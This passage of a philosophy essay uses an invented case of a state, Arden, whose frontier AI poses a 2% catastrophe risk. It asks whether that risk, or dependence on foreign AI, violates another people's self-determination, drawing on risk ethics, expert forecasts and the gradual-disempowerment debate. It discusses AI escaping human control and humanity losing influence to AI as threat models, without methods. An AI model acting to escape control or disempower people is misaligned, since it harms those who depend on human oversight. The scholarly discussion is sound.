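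Letting each state decide alone has the opposite problem. If each of 193 states could build the system and independently had a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the risk was acceptable, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 86%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning actors can each act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits tends to decide for everybody. Only a few states can build frontier AI today, so the real chance may be lower, but it would grow as more states became able to build it.

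The unanimity problem is worst for individualists. If every person's consent were necessary, any one of 8.2 billion people could block the project, and the same rule would let anyone stop airlines from flying over their house. Individualists therefore usually ask whether a risk can be justified to each person who bears it, including someone in Belmar who would gain nothing from Arden's system.

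## Does a risk that may never materialise violate self-determination?

Arden's own assessors give its project a 98% chance of destroying nobody. If all goes well, Arden can say afterwards that it took nothing from Belmar. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called risks that never turn into harm "pure risks". Whether a pure risk can wrong a people depends on why imposing risks is wrong. Philosophers have explained the wrong in terms of expected harm, lost autonomy and domination, but mostly with individuals in mind, so Belmar has to adapt their accounts to a people.

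### Expected harm

The simplest account multiplies a harm by its probability, which gave the figure of 80,000 expected deaths in Belmar. On this account, imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows, because Arden has to decide before it knows the outcome.

Suppose Arden built a chemical plant that was certain to kill 80,000 people in Belmar. The expected deaths would be the same as from the AI system, but only the AI system could end Belmar as a people. The 3.92 million Belmarians who survived the plant could still hold elections and sue Arden. A defender of this account can count the loss of the people itself as a further harm. If ending Belmar is as bad as another million deaths, the expected harm rises to 2% of 5 million, or the equivalent of 100,000 deaths. But nobody knows how to choose the number for that further harm, and individualists would set it at zero. Many people would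 also consider the plant worse, because Arden would build it knowing that it would kill people.

The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* raises the more general problem that, if only the total of gains and losses matters, a large enough gain for one person can justify any loss to another, and exposing someone else to a danger is no different from exposing oneself. Arden's citizens voted on the risk and Belmar's did not, but that difference doesn't change the total. Expected harm helps to compare projects, but it doesn't explain why Belmar has a complaint that Arden's voters lack.

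### Lost safe options

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can take something away even if no harm follows. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes his analogy of someone laying death traps in your way. Even if you never step on one, you have fewer safe paths to choose from. Oberdiek takes from Joseph Raz the idea that people need enough acceptable options to direct their own lives. According to *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, he measures a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use.

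Peoples also choose between options. Belmar might plan to build a railway over 30 years or to revive a dying language in its schools. If Arden's chemical plant made one valley dangerous, Belmar could route the railway through another. A worldwide catastrophe would cut short all its plans, leaving it no safe option. Oberdiek's account therefore fits this risk better than it fits most ordinary risks, which usually leave people plenty of safe choices.

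*Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* disputes that evidence-based risks like this one harm anyone. Suppose a hiker has good reason to think a field is mined, but it isn't. She is sensible to stay out, even though every path across it is safe. Arden's system might also be perfectly safe, and the 2% might reflect only what its assessors don't know. Maheshwari (2021) argues that risk can plausibly count as harmful only when it has harmful effects, such as distress. On this view, Belmar would have been harmed if fear of the system led investors to leave or couples to put off having children, but not if nobody there had heard of the project. Arden could avoid this kind of harm by keeping the project secret, which suggests that Belmar's complaint is not only about harm.

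Oberdiek also thinks that someone who imposes a risk on another person claims authority over that person's life, whether or not harm results. This is close to the symmetry objection, since Arden would be risking Belmar's future as if it were Arden's own.

### Power over another people's safety

Maheshwari and Nyholm think Oberdiek still leaves open what is wrong with having such power, and they explain the wrong as domination. One of their examples comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents threw rocks at self-driving test cars and slashed their tires. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm think the protesters were wronged, even though the cars had injured none of them, because others could decide at will, and without penalty, how safe their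 streets were.

Pettit's definition of domination fits accidents poorly because it requires intentional interference. Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that people can also exercise dominating power through negligence or recklessness. They discuss individuals for simplicity but intend their account to cover groups and institutions. Arden's project would be an extreme case, because Belmar could not move out of danger and a catastrophe would leave nobody to hold Arden responsible.

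So Belmar can object to the risk even if nothing goes wrong, just as it could object to dependence. The account also explains why consent matters, since a people that chooses to run a risk has some control over it, and the same danger does not necessarily dominate them.

But domination depends on who controls a risk, not on how large it is. A fair joint body could end the domination without reducing the 2% risk. And if Arden alone approved a project with a one-in-a-billion risk, it might still dominate Belmar, though hardly anyone would mind. Belmar therefore needs the domination account to explain why Arden may not decide alone, and something like expected harm to explain why this decision matters so much more than others.

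### Why peoples can't forbid every risk

A right against all imposed risk would rule out many ordinary activities. Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the objection that their account makes it wrong to drive a car or play frisbee in a park. The same problem arises between peoples. An airliner from Arden could crash in Belmar, and a container ship from Arden could bring in a pest that ruins Belmar's harvest. If every people could forbid such risks, Belmar would have to ground its own planes too.

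*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two solutions to that problem. A risk might violate rights only above some threshold, or people might be allowed to impose risks if they pay compensation. Both have serious practical problems, but the paper concludes that a right against risk probably fails without an adequate account of the threshold. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination always counts against an activity, though the benefits can outweigh it, as they do with driving. That is reasonable, but someone still has to weigh the benefits against the danger.

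The philosopher Endörfer sees compensation as an important part of a compromise between banning useful but risky activities and allowing them. Compensation can work after an airliner crash, but not after the end of a people. Arden could pay Belmar in advance, but the payment would not amount to consent if Belmar could not refuse. A limit on the risk of catastrophe must therefore be set before anyone takes that risk.

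Regulators already use such limits. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a risk imposed on the public was intolerable if it gave a person more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. For a single accident that would kill 50 or more people, it suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. If Arden's 2% were spread evenly over ten years, the annual risk would be about 1 in 500, ten times the limit for such an accident. The regulator also assumed that the public shares in the benefits of industry, so a foreign people that might get few benefits could reasonably ask for a stricter limit.

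According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Oberdiek uses contractarian principles to set the permissible level of risk. These are, roughly, principles that people could justify to one another. Applied to peoples, this approach would rule out letting any people run a 2% risk of destroying the others if its own voters agree, because after 35 such projects the chance of a catastrophe would be more than half.

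### How small risks add up

That figure comes from a simple formula. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the annual risk is 1%, the chance that it materialises at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Over 50 years it is about 39%. The chance over a century stays below 1% only if the annual risk is below about 1 in 10,000.

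The formula assumes that each year's risk is independent, which may not be true. If the danger depends mainly on whether one engineering method works, ten years with that method could carry a total risk of little more than 1%, because a safe first year would be strong evidence that the method was sound. Independence is a better assumption if engineers try a new and more powerful design every year.

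Because risks add up, a limit on each project is not enough. Peoples could agree on a limit for all projects together, but they would have to share it. If that limit were 1% per century, the risk from Arden's project alone would be twice that.

### What forecasters think the real risk is

Arden's 2% is invented, and estimates for real AI systems vary widely. The most careful recent ones come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts (including computer scientists, economists and technologists), members of the public, and "superforecasters", people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate.

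Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. If progress until 2030 is slow, AI will be a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI will match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median answers:

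| AI progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall risk depends heavily on which scenario is more likely. Experts had earlier given a figure of 23% for the rapid scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, but the institute had to correct its description of that result. The experts had estimated what share of panelists would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match, not how likely the scenario was.

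LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, produced higher figures for the near future. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and a bad hurricane can cause a loss that large without ending a society.

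Individual researchers and executives spread out even further. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe:

- Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, estimates 10 to 20%.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome.
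- The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%.

Hinton said that anyone who gives a probability of doom is "just making a wild guess". Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

Several AI researchers issued warnings in September 2026. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high". In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher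 Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

People who worry about AI are more likely to work on its dangers and speak about them. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled people due to attend a 2026 summit on existential security. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. One commenter pointed out that AI ethicists with other concerns were unlikely to attend such a summit.

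Older surveys had similar problems. The median estimates from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 were 5% or 10% for outcomes such as extinction, depending on the wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey's framing and sponsorship. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' figures were about 2% and 0.4%. So a forecast of mass death can be several times higher than a forecast of extinction. Belmar could lose 400,000 people, a tenth of its population, and still recover as a people.

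### Why the estimates disagree

Different definitions explain only part of the spread. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, compared with 0.12% for the skeptics. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the medians were about 40% and 30%, so much of their disagreement was about how soon things could go wrong.

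Forecasters also disagree about how societies would respond. Some LEAP participants expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Whether that happens depends on politics as much as engineering, and there is no record of similar events from which to calculate the odds.

Averaging the two estimates doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. Statisticians have good reasons for using either. If peoples had agreed on a limit of 2%, the project would be allowed under the geometric mean but forbidden under the ordinary average.

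Decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, from decisions under uncertainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Decisions about frontier AI are clearly made under uncertainty. This is most damaging to the expected harm account, which can't work without probabilities. It is less of a problem for the domination account, since Belmar can still complain that Arden alone chose which estimate to act on.

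Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, offers a way to judge a risk that relies less on numbers, which is to ask how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable. A harm is more abnormal the more special explanation it would need. Winning a lottery is improbable but needs no special explanation, since some ticket has to win. If a well-tested bridge collapses, engineers look for a cause. A catastrophe from an AI system whose makers could not explain how it reached its decisions would be more like the lottery win. Belmar could then object without first agreeing with Arden on whether the risk was 0.12% or 20%, though they might still disagree about what was normal.

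### Who has to prove what

If Belmar has to prove that the risk is above the limit, it will usually fail, because the evidence is in Arden's laboratories and Belmar has few people who can assess it. Arden may also fail if it has to prove that the risk is below the limit. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique could provide quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. AI has changed a great deal since then, but in 2026 the UN panel still noted a lack of reliable control methods. So whether the project goes ahead may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

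Arden is the better candidate. It creates the danger, has most of the evidence and probably stands to gain the most. Wrongly building the system could also do far more harm than wrongly stopping it. Suppose that stopping a safe system would lead to 10 million deaths by delaying cures, while a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people. Building the system would then save lives on average only if the risk was below about 0.12%. This happens to match the skeptics' 2023 estimate, so Arden would have to show that the skeptics were right. If the cures would save 100 million lives, the limit would rise to about 1.2%, still below Arden's own estimate.

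Arden shouldn't bear the whole burden of proof, because nobody can prove that something will never happen, and critics could stop vaccines or power plants by inventing dangers. Belmar should have to give credible evidence of a serious risk before Arden has to answer. In the invented case, Arden's own assessors have already supplied that evidence. For real frontier AI, the expert surveys probably supply it too. They measure the risk poorly, but when the heads of AI companies and many of their researchers give double-digit percentages, a developer state can't reasonably dismiss the danger as foreign alarmism.

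Arden would then have to show that the risk was below the agreed limit, which is easier than proving that the system is perfectly safe. If it couldn't show this yet, it would have to wait or find a safer design.

### Risks that Belmar accepts at home

Suppose about 200 people die on Belmar's roads each year, and its government refuses to lower the speed limit. Arden could accuse Belmar of hypocrisy for tolerating these deaths but not a 2% risk from abroad.

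The size of the danger is part of the answer. At 200 deaths a year, driving would take 400 years to kill 80,000 people, and ordinary road accidents would never end Belmar all at once. Belmarians also have a say over their own roads. Maheshwari and Nyholm draw the same distinction between a driver who chooses to be reckless and a pedestrian whom a company exposes to its experiments.

Belmar's choices at home still limit what it can reasonably demand. If it lets a nuclear plant operate with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, it can't insist that Arden reduce every risk to zero. It could ask Arden to meet the same standard, or a stricter one if the harm would be greater.

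Hypocrisy is a more serious charge if Belmar endangers other peoples too, for example by running a laboratory that experiments with viruses capable of causing a worldwide pandemic. Belmar would then be claiming a permission that it denies to Arden. But this would not make Arden's project acceptable. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that two reckless drivers can dominate each other, and each still has a complaint. Belmar could likewise demand that Arden stop its project, just as Arden could demand that Belmar close the laboratory.

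A government's decision to accept a risk also doesn't show that its people, or even its security experts, accept it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or exceeded what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, supported the survey, and 111 people can't speak for a country. But if former officials think a government is taking too much risk, ordinary Belmarians can still object to Arden's risk-taking even though their own government once did the same.

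## When does change from abroad take away a people's self-rule?

Belmar could come to depend on Arden's systems without anyone dying or any border moving. To object, Belmar has to show that this dependence would differ from the foreign influence every society absorbs. Italians cook with tomatoes from the Americas, and in the late 19th century Japan's government borrowed from German law and hired British railway engineers. Neither people stopped governing itself. If the symmetry objection covered all influence from abroad, it would rule out almost any contact between peoples.

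Five marks can help to tell influence from a loss of self-rule:

- Scale: how much of a people's shared life changes.
- Speed: how fast the change happens compared with how fast the people can adapt.
- Irreversibility: whether the people can undo the change by its own decisions, at a cost it can bear.
- Response: whether its parliament, courts and other institutions can still control the change.
- Refusal: whether the people could have declined the change.

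### Weighing the marks

The size of a change from abroad does not by itself show that a people has lost self-rule. Electricity transformed work and home life in Norway, where foreign investors bought many of the waterfalls that could generate it. In 1906 the Norwegian parliament began to require foreigners to get a license before buying waterfalls, and later laws made many private owners hand over their power plants to the state when their licenses expired. Much of the technology and money came from abroad, but Norwegians set the terms for accepting them.

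Speed matters mainly because institutions are slow. A parliament that needs three years to pass a law can deal with a change that takes 20 years, but probably not with one that takes a few months. Slow change can be dangerous too, because it may never seem urgent enough for anyone to act.

A people can also choose an irreversible change for itself. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes technological lock-in less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others. One of the paper's examples is the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict in Britain over how far apart to lay the rails. The decision became very hard to reverse, but it didn't take away Britain's self-rule, because Parliament had made it.

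The ability to respond comes closest to what self-rule means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control over its future as a collective capacity to "set and reset goals". A people has this capacity on a smaller scale if it can change its mind about its schools or taxes and then change them.

Whether a people could refuse a change matters more for deciding whether anyone has wronged them than for deciding whether they have lost self-rule. A people can lose self-rule without anyone taking it by force, as Newfoundland did. But to be able to refuse, a people also needs acceptable alternatives. Ecuador gave up most of its control over monetary policy when it adopted the US dollar during a banking crisis in 2000. It could have declined, but its alternatives were poor.

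A people therefore loses its self-rule when its institutions can neither control nor undo a change that affects much of its shared life. A people that also had no real chance to refuse the change has a complaint against whoever caused it. The table applies the marks to four cases, from the most familiar to the most speculative.

| Mark | The internet | Tax competition | Dependence on foreign AI | Human institutions no longer steer |
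|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Large | Mostly public finances | Potentially very large | Total |
| Speed | One or two decades | Several decades | Perhaps a decade | Unknown, probably gradual |
| Irreversibility | Hard to leave, easier to regulate | Low if states cooperate | Depends on the cost of switching | Complete |
| Response | Usually possible | Partly possible | Possible at first, harder as skills disappear | Impossible |
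| Refusal | Possible at a high price | Hard for one state alone | Often possible for governments, less often for businesses | Perhaps possible early on |

### The internet and tax competition

When Myanmar began to open up in 2011 after decades of military rule, less than 1% of its population had internet access. By 2020 about 44% did, according to *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. People gained information and new ways to earn money. Some also used online platforms to spread hate speech and disinformation, which worsened ethnic violence.

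The change was large and fast, and Myanmar had little influence over how an American company, Facebook, moderated what its people posted. But the state could still cut off access. After seizing power in February 2021, the army blocked Facebook and repeatedly shut down the internet. Myanmar's people lost their self-rule to their own army, and the army's ability to block outside services did not restore it.

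Tax competition affects less of a society, but it is harder for a single country to refuse. States attract foreign capital with low taxes or bank secrecy, which pressures other states to do the same. Dietsch and Rixen (2014), in *Tax Competition and Global Background Justice*, argue that this undermines fiscal self-determination, a people's ability to choose the size of its public budget and how much to redistribute. States keep the legal power to set taxes but lose some of their ability to achieve what they want with them.

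In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average corporate tax rate fell from 50% in 1975 to 25.7% in 2010. Revenue from the tax remained at about 2.5% of GDP because governments also taxed more kinds of profit. But the tax burden shifted from capital to labor, and from very profitable multinationals to smaller national companies. So rich countries kept their revenue but lost some control over redistribution. Poorer countries often lacked the tax administration to tax more kinds of profit, and lost revenue as well.

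Some economists think governments lowered these taxes because ideas about taxation had changed. Dietsch and Rixen concede that if governments had acted only for domestic reasons, the cuts would have been an exercise of self-determination. Whether a tax cut takes away a people's self-rule therefore depends on why their government made it, so two countries with the same tax rate can differ in this respect.

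Under one proposed test, a state's tax policy wrongs others if the state would not have adopted it without the prospect of attracting foreign capital, and if it also reduces the fiscal self-determination of all states taken together. England may cut taxes because English voters want a smaller state, even if Swedish investment then moves to England. Ireland fails the test because it used a corporate tax rate of 10 to 12.5% to draw in foreign companies. For a time, it attracted up to a quarter of American direct investment in Europe.

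Arden might pass this test if it would have built its system even without customers in Belmar. But a company in Arden would probably fail if it charged Belmar a huge fee for moving its data to a competitor, solely to stop customers leaving. The test is more useful for judging the terms of a sale than the decision to build, and good intentions do not excuse a risk of outright destruction.

*Fiscal Self-Determination* instead treats tax competition as a form of domination, and therefore as harmful no matter how it affects the distribution of income. On this view, Sweden could complain even if the competition made it richer, much as Belmar could complain about an unchecked supplier whose software worked perfectly.

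### An economy that runs on foreign AI

Abungu and colleagues describe six ways in which AI that matched or surpassed people at most economically valuable work could affect the Global South, by which they mean poorer countries but not China. It could:

- make their economies less competitive;
- make their armed conflicts more destructive;
- help authoritarian governments to repress people and stay in power;
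- make it easier to manipulate people;
- deepen the dominance of Western culture;
- escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

They draw on published research and expert predictions, and ask how the technology would interact with problems such as weak courts and dependence on cheap labor. This method can show where countries are vulnerable but not how likely each outcome is. It covers more than 130 very different countries.

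Poorer countries would find the economic effect hardest to refuse. Companies in rich countries have moved telemarketing and IT services to places with lower wages, and they may bring the work home and automate it. A country could lose those jobs even if it bought no AI itself. Like the textbook salesmen in Stilz's example, it had no right to those customers. But if it could no longer pay for schools and courts, its people would lose much of their effective power to govern themselves, even though they kept the legal power.

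Repression fits the symmetry objection less well, because a people would lose self-rule to its own government. Abungu and colleagues mention concerns about AI-powered surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. A foreign supplier of such systems would share responsibility, but stopping Arden from building frontier AI would not make Belmar a democracy.

Some governments have tried to reduce their reliance on foreign systems by buying "sovereign AI", usually meaning systems that run on their own territory. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports on a Stanford University study of such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers argue that the offers often leave buyers dependent on American technology. Buyers gain control over where a system runs and whose laws apply to it, but not over the underlying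 technology.

In June, the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign citizens' use of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the withdrawal to June 12 and the models' return to July 1. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned American developers that the government could suspend their flagship products with little notice. Haefner (2026), in *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, similarly warned the developers' customers, who may not ask who ultimately controls the models they choose.

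The interruption did not end any people's self-rule. It lasted less than three weeks, and customers could switch to other models. At a technology fair in Paris that month, executives from Siemens, Renault and Orange said they used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, Sputnik reported. A large company can afford this more easily than a small ministry. If Belmar's benefits office relied on a single model, three weeks without it could leave pensions unpaid, even if Arden did not mean to pressure Belmar.

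### When human institutions no longer steer

A people could also lose its self-rule without another people gaining control over it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society in many small steps, without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

Their explanation is that institutions serve people partly because voters and customers can demand it, and partly because institutions have needed human labor. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs enough people to cooperate. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that replaced people would outcompete those that did not. People would then have less bargaining power, since a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labor. Losses of economic,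 political and cultural influence would reinforce each other, because economic power affects politics and culture, which also affect how people run the economy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values.

The argument is theoretical, and critics dispute several of its steps. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people would still own the companies and machines, and could tax whatever AI earned. Most people might lose their influence, but a small group of owners and officials would keep theirs. The essay's author thinks all humans could lose power even if engineers worked out how to align AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

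If the few people still in charge lived in Arden, Belmar would have lost its self-rule just as completely. The main difference is that its people would know who was responsible.

Formal ownership may not guarantee control either. Britain's tax authority works in the king's name, but the king does not decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. English kings lost their power through open conflict, though. Parliament's forces fought Charles I for years before his execution in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If people could lose control only through conflicts like these, they would at least notice and could resist.

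Jedlička expects such resistance and criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as passive onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. They did not stop mechanization, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often brief. Resistance is a sign that people object, but their institutions may no longer be able to respond. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because the European Union, the United States and China regulate it so differently. Some peoples might therefore keep much more control than others.

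*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people could deal with a gradual problem as it emerged, with help from AI. In *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replies that even AI representatives fully loyal to their users might fail to solve collective problems. Suppose several small states were in an arms race and each had a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make threats they could not take back. The co-author is unsure which is more likely, and thinks it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

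*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, and they permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. The paper does not assume that dependence always leads to permanent disempowerment. A rich and comfortable population could meet both conditions, while a poor country that can still replace its foreign software meets neither.

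### Why peoples adopt foreign AI

Peoples mostly adopt foreign AI because they want it. A clinic in Belmar that buys software to read X-rays is not Arden's victim, and a ban on such software would take away a future Belmarians had chosen. Abungu and colleagues cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did, apparently because they expected to benefit from it. But Brazilians trusted AI much more than they understood it, so they may be adopting it willingly without being well informed.

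Some people may want AI to make important public decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Belmar's voters could reasonably agree and hand such decisions to AI, and they would still govern themselves as long as they could take the decisions back.

A people can also refuse change from abroad in many fields. Belmar's parliament can require a human official to decide benefit claims, and its schools can keep using their own textbooks. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

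Open-weight models give peoples more choice, because their developers publish the trained model for others to download, adapt and run themselves. Arden could withhold the next version but could not switch off a copy on Belmar's own computers. Siemens, for example, uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, according to Sputnik.

Belmar would still need chips, electricity and skilled staff, and it would inherit the developers' choices. Jedlička mentions reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions. So an open-weight model can protect Belmar's ministries from a sudden loss of service better than it can protect Belmar's public debate from foreign influence.

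### Private choices and competition

Someone who uses a foreign chatbot chooses only for herself, but many private choices can add up to a change that nobody voted for. In 19th-century Ireland, many Irish-speaking parents raised their children in English because they would need it for work or emigration. Famine and English-language schooling also reduced the number of Irish speakers. After independence, the state made Irish an official language and taught it in schools, but most Irish people still speak English at home.

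Some communities make such choices together. Many Amish communities in the United States forbid telephones in the house but allow a shared one outside, because they think a phone at home would weaken family and community life. A country of 4 million people can't deliberate about every device, but its parliament can decide what to leave to individuals. If Belmar's parliament understood the likely effects of foreign AI, had the power to limit them and chose not to, private adoption would count as the people's choice. It would not count if Belmar had come to depend on foreign AI before parliament could act.

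Competition can make even a deliberate decision less free. Suppose Belmar and a neighboring country each score their situation on a combination of income and control over their own affairs. If neither buys Arden's systems, each scores 100. If only one buys, it wins customers from the other and scores 110, while its neighbor falls to 80. If both buy, neither gains an advantage and both lose some control, so each scores 95.

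Belmar does better by buying both when its neighbor doesn't buy (110 rather than 100) and when it does (95 rather than 80). The same is true of its neighbor, so both buy and end up worse off than if neither had. Dietsch and Rixen describe tax competition similarly, as a pressure that states create by their own acts but can only remove together.

One way to test whether competition has taken away a people's choice is to ask whether they would sign a binding agreement that neither they nor their competitors will buy the systems. Belmar would sign in this example, because it scores 100 if neither country buys and 95 if both do. If each country instead scored 120 when both bought, Belmar would refuse, and competition would only have hurried a purchase it wanted to make.

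### Belmar's 40%

The dependence that Arden's assessors thought possible within ten years would clearly meet the criterion of scale. It would probably meet the criterion of speed too, but this is less clear because Belmar would hold two or three elections in that time and could change course after any of them.

The forecast gives a 40% chance that Belmar becomes dependent on Arden's systems, but it does not show whether Belmar could later leave. Suppose Belmar's government spends $40 billion a year. If replacing the systems cost $4 billion over five years, it would take 2% of the budget each year, which is expensive but affordable. If it cost $100 billion over the same period, it would take half the budget each year, and Belmar could not realistically leave. If leaving would be unaffordable in half of the cases in which Belmar became dependent, the chance of irreversible dependence would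 be 20%.

The greater worry is that Belmar would lose its ability to respond. After ten years, many of the officials who knew how to run the benefits system without Arden's software would have retired. Parliament could still pass laws, but it might have to ask Arden's engineers whether anyone could carry them out. Belmar could slow this loss by keeping a second supplier and training replacements, but it would have to start while it still had people who could train them.

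Belmar's ministries could refuse Arden's systems, but many of its exporters could not do so without losing customers to foreign competitors. If parliament knew the cost of leaving the contracts, had an affordable alternative and signed anyway, Belmar would have only a weak complaint against Arden. The complaint would be much stronger if Arden's companies had hidden that cost, or if Belmar had signed only because its competitors already had.

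## How earlier clashes were argued: nuclear tests, rising seas and a Nile dam

Governments have already had disputes much like the one between Arden and Belmar, over nuclear fallout, rising seas and the water of the Nile. None produced a ruling that one people's project had violated another's self-determination, though the International Court of Justice (ICJ) twice came close to the question.

### Fallout over Australia

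France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in 1960 and later moved its tests to the Pacific, mainly to Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia. The Government of Australia's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1973) lists 29 explosions there from 1966 to 1972, all in the atmosphere. Winds carried debris around the southern hemisphere in three to four weeks, and rain brought some of it down over Australia. At talks in Paris in April 1973, France refused to stop testing or to give Australia the dates and expected size of the next tests. Australia and New Zealand each sued France the following month.

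Australia's claim was largely about who had the right to decide. It argued that fallout deposited without its consent violated its sovereignty and impaired its right to determine "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". Australia appealed to sovereignty rather than self-determination, but Belmar could make almost the same argument about Arden's system.

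Australia argued that control mattered because a government can regulate a source of radiation such as a hospital's X-ray machines, limiting the dose and weighing the danger against the benefit to its own population. It can do neither with fallout from another country's bomb. The French tests exposed Australians to radiation for France's benefit. Maheshwari and Nyholm make a similar complaint of domination about self-driving cars. Australia also counted fear as an injury, even if nobody could trace an illness to the tests.

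France made its own claim in a diplomatic note of February 1973. Its ambassador pointed out that foreign armies had invaded France three times within a century, and said the country needed nuclear weapons until there was real disarmament. A French embassy paper listed among the weapons' purposes a voice in settling world issues and "of course her own future".

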